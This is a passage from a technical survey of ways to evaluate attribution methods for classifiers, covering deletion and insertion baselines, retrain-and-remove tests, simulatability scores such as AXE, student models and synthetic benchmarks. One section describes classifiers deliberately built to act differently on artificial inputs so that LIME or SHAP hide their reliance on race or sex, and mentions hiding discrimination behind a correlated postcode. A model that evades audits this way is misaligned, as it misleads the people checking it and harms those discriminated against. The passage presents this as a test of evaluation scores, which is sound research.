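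The deletion ranking changed so much between baselines that Picard and colleagues consider it unreliable for comparing methods. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Published comparisons that used a single baseline are therefore less trustworthy, since a researcher could have picked, deliberately or not, the baseline that favours a new method.

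They also offer proofs for linear models. The first shows that with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the best possible deletion score, which agrees with the formula above. The second proposition says that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the baseline adds random noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, but this gets the order backwards. Such noise raises a feature by ½ on average, so a low deletion score requires removing the features with the smallest coefficients first. In the running example, the gradient's order gives expected outputs of 8, 9.5, 10 and 10, a sum of 37.5, while the reverse order gives 8, 8, 8.5 and 10, a sum of 34.5. The proposition would hold for noise that lowers the features on average. The larger claim, that the best method for a linear model depends on the baseline, is still correct, as the comparison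 of zeros with data means shows.

Insertion looked much better in the experiments because its ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across baselines on the ResNet50, though somewhat less so on the vision transformer. Picard and colleagues still distrust it. They measured the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data.

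The difference comes from the starting images. Deletion starts with the real photograph, and much of the area under its curve accumulates while the image is still recognizable. Insertion starts with an image of only baseline values, so the methods that do best are those that make it resemble the network's training images within a few steps. That may explain why insertion's ranking of methods barely depends on the baseline. Insertion therefore mostly measures how the network handles strange images, and its stable ranking is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

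Novello, Fel and Vigouroux also prefer deletion, for the same reason, in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). They add that sharp maps, which concentrate on a few decisive regions, tend to score better on deletion, while spread-out maps, which bring in secondary information early, tend to score better on insertion. They use this to explain why RISE does well on insertion and their own method does well on deletion. Preferring deletion therefore benefits their method, but this doesn't affect the point about sharpness.

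Combining the insertion and deletion scores does not solve the problem. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting deletion from insertion, and found stable rankings for six methods. When Picard and colleagues tried this on 12 methods and 10 baselines, the result still depended on the baseline. They suspect the earlier test lacked baselines that remove a lot of information.

### Looking for a better baseline

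Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove the information in a region without producing an image unlike anything in the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. Baselines that reduced the network's class scores more also pushed the image further out of distribution. Many baselines were also not neutral, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image consisting only of the baseline.

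A generative model can instead fill the gap with realistic content, but Picard and colleagues object to this with the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the explanation gets a bad score. This objection is serious for debugging, where the background is often the suspected problem.

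Their own baseline depends on the network and is the same for every photograph. They search for an image that produces zero activity in the network's penultimate layer, so that the final layer receives no information and its output consists only of its built-in constants. The search uses the Fourier representation, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, or phase. It fixes the strengths $r$ at their average over the dataset and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

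$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \; \big\| f_\ell \big( \mathcal{F}^{-1}( r e^{i\varphi} ) \big) \big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the wave patterns back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer. Fixing the strengths keeps the result closer to a natural image.

This baseline removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training distribution. The researchers set out to improve these two properties, but they did not show that the baseline gives more trustworthy rankings of explanation methods. The search may also stop at an imperfect solution, and each network needs its own baseline image. Even if an image is neutral as a whole, a patch of it may not be neutral in the middle of a photograph, because the edges of the patch are still unnatural.

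*c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) scores an explanation without using a baseline. It leaves the highlighted features alone and searches for the smallest change to the others that alters the predicted class. If the highlighted features matter, that change should be large. Explanations must cover similar areas to be compared fairly, because highlighting more of the image makes the prediction harder to change. In one example, a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, the required change was 0.6297 for a LIME explanation and 0.6154 for a plain square of the same size in the centre. LIME scored higher, as expected, but the gap is small. The search also relies on adversarial attacks, algorithms that find subtle changes designed to fool a network, so this score too depends on how the network behaves on unusual inputs.

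### Retraining after removal

The output may fall after a removal because information was lost or because the altered image is unlike the training images. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second cause with a classifier of points in a plane. The training data determine the boundary between the classes where there are points, but elsewhere its position depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's random starting weights. Setting one coordinate to zero can move every point into that arbitrary region. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 50%, so the coordinate looks crucial even if the other one is enough to classify the points.

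Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the altered images still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it in that form.

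Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator explains every training and test image, replaces a given share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The lower the network's accuracy on the altered test images, the better the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues repeated this for shares from 10% to 90%, training five networks at each share to even out random differences. Because ROAR scores a method across a dataset, it cannot evaluate a single explanation.

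The first test of this idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as features were removed, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

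On photographs from ImageNet and two smaller datasets of birds and food, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals) did no better than a random ordering of pixels or a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. Two methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from several noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

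ROAR tests a different network from the one that Integrated Gradients explained, so its results are not enough to conclude that the method is useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

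This difference matters when debugging a classifier. The X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, although a shadow on the lung also predicts disease. A faithful explanation ranks the watermark first. ROAR removes the watermark from every image, the new network learns to use the shadow, and accuracy hardly drops, so the explanation scores poorly even though it found the fault. Hooker and colleagues reply that redundant features can be detected because accuracy drops sharply once all of them are removed, which is why they test several removal levels. But if accuracy drops only after both the watermark and the shadow are removed, the test doesn't show which one the original classifier used.

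### Information in the shape of the gap

Retraining creates another problem, since the new network can learn from the location of the missing pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object. ROAR covers it with grey, and the new network learns to answer correctly from the position of the grey area. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation receives a bad score.

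They separate the two sources of information with an identity from information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the evaluator replaced, and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. Only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, should count towards the score. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third can offset it. With a fixed fill colour, a network can easily detect which pixels are missing, so the third term is close to zero and the score includes nearly all the information in the mask.

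The masks alone can leak much of the information about the class. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks without any pixel values. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Qin and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an explanation method was trained together with its own classifier. The classifier reached 72% accuracy from a single irrelevant pixel because the choice of pixel encoded the label.

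Rong and colleagues fill the gaps less conspicuously. They estimate each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{\text{missing}} = \tfrac{1}{6} \sum_{\text{4 direct}} x_{\text{neighbour}} + \tfrac{1}{12} \sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x_{\text{neighbour}}$$

Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the pattern. Rong and colleagues used this fill with the original network, without retraining it, and called the method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

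They compared eight methods by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods, with rank correlations of about 0 whether or not they retrained the classifier. Their new fill raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. It also brought the rankings with and without retraining close together, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Retraining therefore seemed unnecessary, and without it, scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR on the same computer.

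These results are strong on consistency and computation, but they are weaker evidence that the rankings are *correct*, since two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are both persistently biased toward blurry maps. An earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) suggests the same bias. The paper's proposed method did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps, but it did about as well after its developers smoothed its maps. Smoothing may average away some noise, but it uses no further information about the classifier, so at least part of the smooth maps' advantage may come from the shape of the removed regions.

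Filling a gap from its surroundings also has the weakness that Picard and colleagues found in generative models. It should work well for a small watermark on a plain background, because the filled image will look much like one without the watermark. But if the fault is a snowy background, some of the snow's colour will spread back into the gaps. Qin and colleagues also note that there is little to interpolate from when very few pixels remain.

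### Training an explanation method on the score

If a deletion or insertion score defines a good explanation, the logical step is to optimise that score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with a method called Ra-NEM, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to produce an importance map from the classifier's internal representations. Each training step keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, where $k$ is chosen at random, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred version of the image. The second network is trained to keep the probability of the original class as high as possible. Selecting the top $k$ pixels provides no useful gradient because each pixel is either kept or replaced, so the training uses a smooth approximation of the selection.

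This objective directly optimises only insertion. Møller and colleagues treat deletion as covered because their deletion formula removes the *least* important pixels first, which is insertion in reverse when both use the same fill. The training does not directly target the deletion score in *RISE*, which removes the most important pixels first.

One experiment compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. The score was the area under the insertion curve, with missing pixels blurred, minus the area under the deletion curve, with missing pixels set to zero.

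| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier relative of Ra-NEM) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, so optimising a score during training does not guarantee the best score on new images. The second network has to predict a map for each new photograph, and Møller and colleagues found that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area. RISE instead runs the classifier on many altered copies of the photograph it is explaining.

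Some evidence suggests that Ra-NEM does not win only because its training uses the same fills as the score. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 for the version trained with all three fills. Ra-NEM also beat RISE and Integrated Gradients on that classifier whether the score used noise, zeros or blur. Three fills are still a narrow test compared with the 11 baselines that changed the rankings in Picard and colleagues' experiments.

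Ra-NEM's win on this score shows that it is good at finding pixels that preserve the classifier's output when the rest of the image is blank, blurred or noisy. The result also gives other methods a target. RISE scored only 0.253 on ConvNeXt, so there were clearly better orderings to find. But a method trained to keep the class probability high may also learn to exploit the classifier's odd reactions to such images, which would raise its score too. Møller and colleagues also point out that Ra-NEM's maps give only an order, so the values do not measure how much each pixel contributes. An engineer choosing between Ra-NEM and RISE for debugging would need evidence from a test that Ra-NEM was not trained on.

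## Scoring an explanation by predicting the model from it

Deletion and insertion scores require running the classifier on altered inputs, and many of their problems come from how strange those inputs are. Another way to test an explanation is to predict the classifier's outputs from it. If the explanation describes how the classifier uses its features, the predictions should be accurate.

Simulatability is how well a person or program can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, describe two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor also sees the model's output for that input, and predicts the output for a changed input.

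Forward simulation can be too easy, so a meaningful test has to prevent the predictor from reading the model's output off the explanation. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5, 9), the SHAP attributions are (3, 0.5, 0) and the average output is 4.5. These numbers add up to 8, which is exactly the model's output. But the attributions (0, 0, 3.5) also lead to 8, even though they credit only the feature that the model ignores. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn against a less obvious form of this mistake, predicting a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. Invented attributions with the same totals would produce the same predictions.

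### Adding up one curve per feature

Selbæk and Hammer do this by predicting cases that the explanation has never covered. Their score takes four steps:

1. Compute the explanations on the training data only.
2. Turn them into one curve $c_j$ per feature, which gives the feature's effect at each of its values. Shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data.
3. For a new case, read each curve at the case's own feature value and add the readings to the model's average output $\bar{f}$.
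4. Compare the results with the model's actual outputs on held-out data.

In symbols, the predictor and its score are

$$g(x) = \bar{f} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_j(x_j), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{test}}\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{f}_{\text{test}}$ is the average output on the held-out data. A perfect predictor has an $R^2$ of 1. Always guessing that average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

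Two of the compared methods already consist of curves. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets a feature to one value in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for many values gives the curve. If the features are height and weight, this can create unrealistic combinations, such as a person who is two metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these combinations. ALE splits the range of heights into narrow intervals. For the people in each interval, it measures the average change in the output when their height is moved from one end of the interval to the other. It then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest to form the curve.

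SHAP gives a separate number for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself, divide the points equally among 20 bins, and draw a line through the bin averages. For LIME, whose coefficients are slopes, they first multiply each coefficient by the distance between the feature's value and its mean.

On the linear example, all these methods would get a perfect score, provided LIME runs without its penalty. Integrated Gradients would too, even with a baseline of zero, because shifting the curves to average zero removes the baseline's effect. The choice between zeros and data means therefore doesn't change this score, although it reversed the deletion ranking.

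Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real tabular datasets and 9 synthetic designs. For each, they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 random splits. The table shows the average $R^2$ on the real datasets. For the last column, they used regression to fit a weight for each curve instead of just adding the curves up.

| Method | Curves added as they are | Weights refitted |
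|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

LIME gains the most from refitting because the software's default settings penalise large coefficients, which makes its curves too flat. For a model that is a sum of single-feature effects, curves with perfect shapes but half the correct height would score only 0.75. This matters to someone who wants to know the size of an effect, though it may not matter to someone who uses LIME to find the most important features.

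Refitting also shrinks SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from the heights of the curves, which a single weight per feature can correct. The difference between ALE and PDP is too small to establish with 13 datasets. Selbæk and Hammer left out a dataset on which PDP's poor description of one support vector machine dominated the averages, so 0.702 overstates how reliable PDP is.

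### Correlated features and interactions

SHAP's lead disappears when the features are independent. It scored below PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, with independent features, the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible approximation of the model by a sum of single-feature curves. SHAP can therefore at best match PDP, and estimation error makes it slightly worse.

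Correlation between features can affect the scores of PDP, SHAP and ALE differently. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Setting either feature to any value and averaging over the other gives zero, so the PDP curves are flat and PDP scores 0, whether or not the features are correlated. Suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, so the output is always $x_1^2$. The SHAP value of each feature is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 - 1)$. The two SHAP curves plus the average output of 1 equal $x_1^2$, so SHAP predicts the model perfectly and scores 1. ALE also scores 1 here, because it uses only combinations of feature values that occur in the data.

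The binning might also give SHAP an unfair advantage. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own outputs in the same way, without any explanation. With refitted weights, these curves scored 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and PDP. So binning alone does not account for SHAP's score, but it may still contribute to its lead. In the example with $x_2 = x_1$, SHAP's curves work because each bin averages over cases that really occur.

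If the two features are independent instead, every method scores 0 on $f = x_1 x_2$. The output depends entirely on an interaction (the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other), which a sum of separate curves cannot express. Individual SHAP values contain some of that information. SHAP gives each feature 3 at the input (2, 3) and −3 at (2, −3), but both inputs fall into the same bin for $x_1$, where the values cancel out. Curves for pairs of features could capture interactions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Selbæk and Hammer point out that choosing which pairs to keep would bring back the fitting they wanted to avoid.

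An explanation can also omit a rare fault and still score well. Suppose 1% of X-rays have a watermark that raises the predicted probability of disease by 0.5 and is unrelated to the other features. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, an otherwise perfect explanation that leaves out the watermark loses only about 0.03 in $R^2$. That is less than a third of the gap between SHAP and PDP, although the watermark may be the fault an engineer is looking for.

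### AXE: predicting from similar cases

AXE, a score from Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the classifier's decision from similar cases. For each case, it works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
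3. Predict the classifier's decision from its decisions on these neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction matches the classifier's actual decision.

The score is the share of cases predicted correctly. Evaluators can compute it for every $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve. A case should not count among its own neighbours, because with $k = 1$ it could supply the answer. The published algorithm does not state this rule explicitly. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which returns to AXE, stresses that each case needs its own nearest-neighbour model, built on the features named in its explanation.

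Rawal and colleagues scored four explanation methods on one patient whom a neural network classified as diabetic, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. The difference between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is only one neighbour, so such scores mean little until they are averaged over many cases.

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE around three principles. The first, local contextualization, is that a score should not always prefer the same explanation for different inputs. The second, model relativism, is that a score should not always prefer the same explanation for different models. The third, on-manifold evaluation, is that a score should not change when the model changes only on inputs unlike the real data.

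They use the first two principles to criticise comparisons with ground truth. Some benchmarks, such as Han and colleagues' test, treat the coefficients of a linear model as the true importances for every input, so the same feature is always expected to rank first. Common measures of agreement are also coarse. If the coefficients are (0.7, 0.3), all explanations with two positive numbers in the right order receive the same score. These explanations would score the same if the coefficients were (0.99, 0.01), although the second feature would then hardly matter.

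Part of this criticism applies to AXE too. For a given model and input, AXE scores (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) identically, because it uses only the order of the features. It also ignores signs, so it would give the same score to two explanations that differ only on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against a loan applicant.

The third principle rules out scores that depend on altered inputs. A familiar objection to such scores is that they favour methods built on the same alterations. Rawal and colleagues also give an example in which the alterations are hard to choose. The data form four clusters, centred at (±2, ±2), and the model returns 1 when $x_1$ is positive. To score an explanation at (2, 2), an evaluator might add noise to the top feature and measure how much the output changes. With little noise, the output stays at 1 whether the top feature is $x_1$ or $x_2$. With more noise,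 changing $x_1$ affects the output, but many of the altered points no longer resemble the data. AXE uses neighbouring data points instead of noise. Neighbours that are similar on $x_1$ all have the output 1, while those similar on $x_2$ are split between 0 and 1.

AXE did best in a test on deliberately deceptive models. These models based their decisions on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that LIME or SHAP would identify a harmless feature instead. Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with PGI, which measures how much the output changes when noise disturbs the top features, and PGU, which does the same for the remaining features. They built explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a harmless one, and checked which scored better.

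AXE scored the explanations that named the protected feature above the misleading ones in all ten combinations of dataset and deceptive model. PGI failed to do so in three combinations and PGU in seven. AXE scores were between 0.955 and 1.000 for the correct explanations and between 0.680 and 0.765 for the misleading ones. This was an easy case for a score based on the top feature, because a single feature determined almost every decision. Rawal and colleagues also found that PGI and PGU ranked random explanations surprisingly high on ordinary models.

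### Teaching a student model

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measure how much an explanation helps another model to learn. The classifier acts as the teacher, and a student model learns to copy its outputs from examples. One student also receives the teacher's explanations during training, while another gets only the examples. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without any explanations. The score is the difference in how often they match the teacher:

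$$\text{Gain} = A(\text{student with explanations}) - A(\text{student without})$$

where $A$ is the share of new inputs on which the student and the teacher agree. Withholding the explanations at test time prevents a simple trick. An explanation could highlight the start of a text for every positive prediction and the words after that for every negative one. A predictor that saw these highlights would get every answer right without learning which words matter to the teacher.

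The main experiment used a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. Each explanation method highlighted the top 10% of tokens (the words or parts of words into which the classifier splits a text). Some students learned to direct their attention (the weights a network uses to combine tokens) towards the highlights. Others learned to predict both the teacher's output and the highlights, which is called multitask learning. The table shows the accuracy of three students after multitask learning on 4,000 reviews. BERT-base and BERT-large are language models of different sizes, and BiLSTM is an older type of network.

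| Highlights during training | BERT-base | BERT-large | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 93.7% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 94.1% | 94.3% | 75.8% |
| Words that encode the answer | 93.4% | 93.1% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 94.0% | 94.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 94.5% | 94.6% | 78.8% |
| The teacher's attention | 96.0% | 95.4% | 78.1% |

Across all the students and training methods, the teacher's attention weights helped most, followed by Integrated Gradients and the related method layer conductance. LIME and the plain gradient were among the weakest. The BiLSTM in the table benefited from the attention weights even though it has no attention mechanism, so their success is not just a result of training students to match attention weights.

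However, LIME came first for the same teacher on two removal scores, which resemble insertion and deletion. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME fitting its explanations to texts with words missing. On average, their own rankings agreed only moderately with those from the removal scores.

To check whether the gain reflects the quality of an explanation, they removed more and more of the highlights that people had made. The students' accuracy fell as more highlights were removed, with a correlation of −0.72. This is encouraging, but missing highlights are a much simpler fault than highlights on plausible words that the teacher does not use.

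### How much of the score comes from the student

Selbæk and Hammer object that the student's own abilities affect the result. A stronger student may learn more from the same explanation or find patterns that the explanation never contained. The table supports their objection, since DeepLIFT was the second-best method for BERT-large but made BERT-base less accurate than having no explanation. Random words raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 4.7 points. That gain was not statistically significant, but it suggests that an improvement may not come entirely from an explanation's content, so it is important to compare each method with random highlights as well as with none.

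One reply is to average over different students, as Pruthi and colleagues recommend. They compared rankings from 21 pairs of setups with different students or training methods and found an average Kendall rank correlation of 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two setups on average put about three quarters of the pairs of methods in the same order. Changing only the settings of one type of student left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.95. These results support the conclusion that attention worked well for this teacher, but they don't justify conclusions about small differences between methods in the middle of the ranking.

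Another option is to limit what the student can learn without explanations. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) describes giving the student a simpler architecture than the teacher or less training data. When Pruthi and colleagues used people's judgements and highlights as the teacher, the highlights added 6.0 points to a student's accuracy with 600 reviews but only 2.9 with 1,200. Limiting the student may therefore reveal a difference that would otherwise be missed, though the size of the gain still depends on the student.

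Adding curves without fitted weights removes the need for a student, but it assumes a reader who uses every curve exactly as given and cannot combine features. Allowing that reader to rescale the curves raised LIME's score by 0.222. A fixed rule makes comparisons easier to reproduce, but it favors some explanation methods over others.

More recent evidence from language models also suggests that the choice of predictor matters. Hong and Roth took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage, and explained a model's answer to one question in each pair. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the first model's answer to the other question. For Llama-3-8B, naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exact matches by 16.9 percentage points, while naming the most influential word lowered it by 0.3 points. Hong and Roth also ran a test in which they trained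 student models instead of using GPT-5-mini. For feature attributions, the gains in the two tests had weak or negative rank correlations. They calculated each correlation from only three models and two closely related measures of accuracy, so this is weak evidence that the tests really disagree.

They also tested whether explanations, in this case the models' own step-by-step reasoning, reveal something about a particular model or just help with the task in general. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit may have come from information about the passage. An evaluator can run the same check on attributions by giving the predictor an explanation of a different model.

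None of these automatic predictors can replace a person. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that Pruthi and colleagues got significantly different results with human participants than with student models.

### A feature that predicts the model without being used

Correlated features are a serious problem for all three scores when the aim is to find a fault. Suppose half of the X-rays have the watermark that the classifier relies on, half show the lung shadow that it ignores, and the two are both present or both absent in 95% of cases. The shadow then predicts the classifier's decision 95% of the time, so an explanation that wrongly names the shadow gets about 0.95 on AXE with one feature and a reasonable number of neighbours. A curve that attributes the decisions entirely to the shadow has an $R^2$ of 0.80, about the same as SHAP's average on the real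 datasets. A student model that learned to use the shadow would also match the classifier on 95% of new X-rays.

Removing the shadow from an image would expose the mistake, because the classifier's output would not change. AXE's third principle excludes that test because the altered image might not resemble real data. The principle protects against models that behave deceptively on artificial inputs, but it leaves AXE with little evidence when two features nearly always occur together. The same weakness could help a company hide discrimination by naming a postcode closely correlated with race.

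An evaluator can tell the two explanations apart without artificial images by scoring them on the 5% of X-rays where the watermark and the shadow give different predictions. The watermark correctly predicts the model's decision on all of these X-rays, and the shadow on none. An evaluator who suspects a particular feature should therefore report the score on such cases separately, and collect more if there are too few.

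## Building tests in which the important features are known

X-rays on which the watermark and the lung shadow point to different diagnoses are rare, but an evaluator can make as many as needed by adding a watermark to some images and leaving it off others. There are four main ways to build such a test, and each requires some assumption.

| What the evaluator builds | Known for certain | Assumed |
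|---|---|---|
| A model written by hand | every step of the model's calculation | the rule that turns the calculation into importances |
| Synthetic data | the rule that produced the labels | the trained model learned that rule |
| Real data with a planted feature | where the feature is | the trained model uses the feature and little else |
| Images with removable parts | how the output changes when a part disappears | parts can be judged one at a time |

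### Measuring agreement with the known answer

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, collect six measures of agreement between an explanation and a ground truth. Two are especially common. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ truly most important features that are also among the explanation's top $k$. Rank correlation compares the complete orderings. A third common measure is the share of attribution on irrelevant features:

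$$\text{Irrelevant share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

where $U$ is the set of features known not to matter. The measures penalise different mistakes. Suppose the true importances are (3, 1, 0).

| Explanation | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation | Irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1 | ½ | 0.5 | ⅓ |

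Rank correlation gives these explanations the same score, although only (3, 1, 2) assigns importance to a feature that has no effect. Someone looking for a fault would waste time investigating that feature.

### A model written by hand

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small neural networks by formula instead of training them. Each network does one simple thing, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another, and comes with a generator of matching data. This resembles unit tests in software, which check one behaviour at a time.

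Every method had an error close to zero on the weighted sum, but the cancellation test was harder. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions on the handwritten network and on an ordinary network trained on the same data.

| Method | Handwritten network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
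| LIME without its penalty | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

In the handwritten network, a cancellation makes the gradient zero, so Integrated Gradients assigns no importance to either feature. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves some gradient. Integrated Gradients slightly outperforms Shapley sampling on the trained network, so the ranking can change when a network implements the same behaviour differently. The trained network also made errors, so its true importances are less certain.

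Even when the whole calculation is known, there is more than one way to divide the credit between features. In another test, a feature $c$ decides how much weight $x$ gets. Suppose the output is $x$ when $c = 0$ and $3x$ when $c = 1$, and the baseline is all zeros. For the input $x = 2$, $c = 1$, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues define the ground truth by removing $x$ first and then $c$, which gives $x$ all 6 and $c$ nothing. The exact Shapley values are 4 and 2. In the cancellation test, they remove the cancelling feature first. If $x$ would contribute 6 and a second feature cancels it, their ground truth is 6 and −6, while the Shapley values are 3 and −3. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore lose marks on both tests, because Shapley values divide the credit differently from the ground truth.

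Handwritten models are better suited to testing whether software works as its designers intended. One such network has features that cannot affect the predicted class probabilities, so they should receive no attribution. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used Captum library, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong output, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

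### Synthetic data with a known rule

A synthetic dataset is easier to combine with an ordinary trained model, but the model may not learn the rule that produced the labels. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset whose labels depend on features A and B, where A is correlated with C and B with D. A model can predict well from C and D alone, and an explanation that correctly names those two features would fail a test that expects A and B.

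OpenXAI avoids this problem by generating well-separated clusters of cases with independent features and a known set of relevant features in each cluster. Agarwal and colleagues prove that an accurate model must then follow the known importances. This guarantee depends on excluding correlated features, which are a major reason why real faults are hard to find. For logistic regression on real data, OpenXAI instead scores explanations against the model's coefficients. On a home-equity credit dataset, the gradient gets a rank correlation of 1.000 and SHAP gets 0.291. As with Han and colleagues' coefficient test, this gap mostly reflects a choice between two meanings of importance.

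*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses synthetic data with a known feature distribution to calculate exact Shapley values for a trained model, which is usually impossible with real data. The evaluator still has to decide how to fill in missing features. Filling them in according to their correlations can give credit to a feature the model never uses, while treating them as independent keeps the explanation closer to the model. Liu and colleagues recommend treating features as independent when explaining why a model denied a loan.

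A recent benchmark shows how much can depend on the assumption that the model learned the rule. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 20 features and three classes, and compared a new explanation method with four existing ones. The new method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient through a matrix built from gradients on the training data. The filter drops directions in which the training gradients are weak. These are the results for a linear rule that uses only five features:

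| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap | Irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
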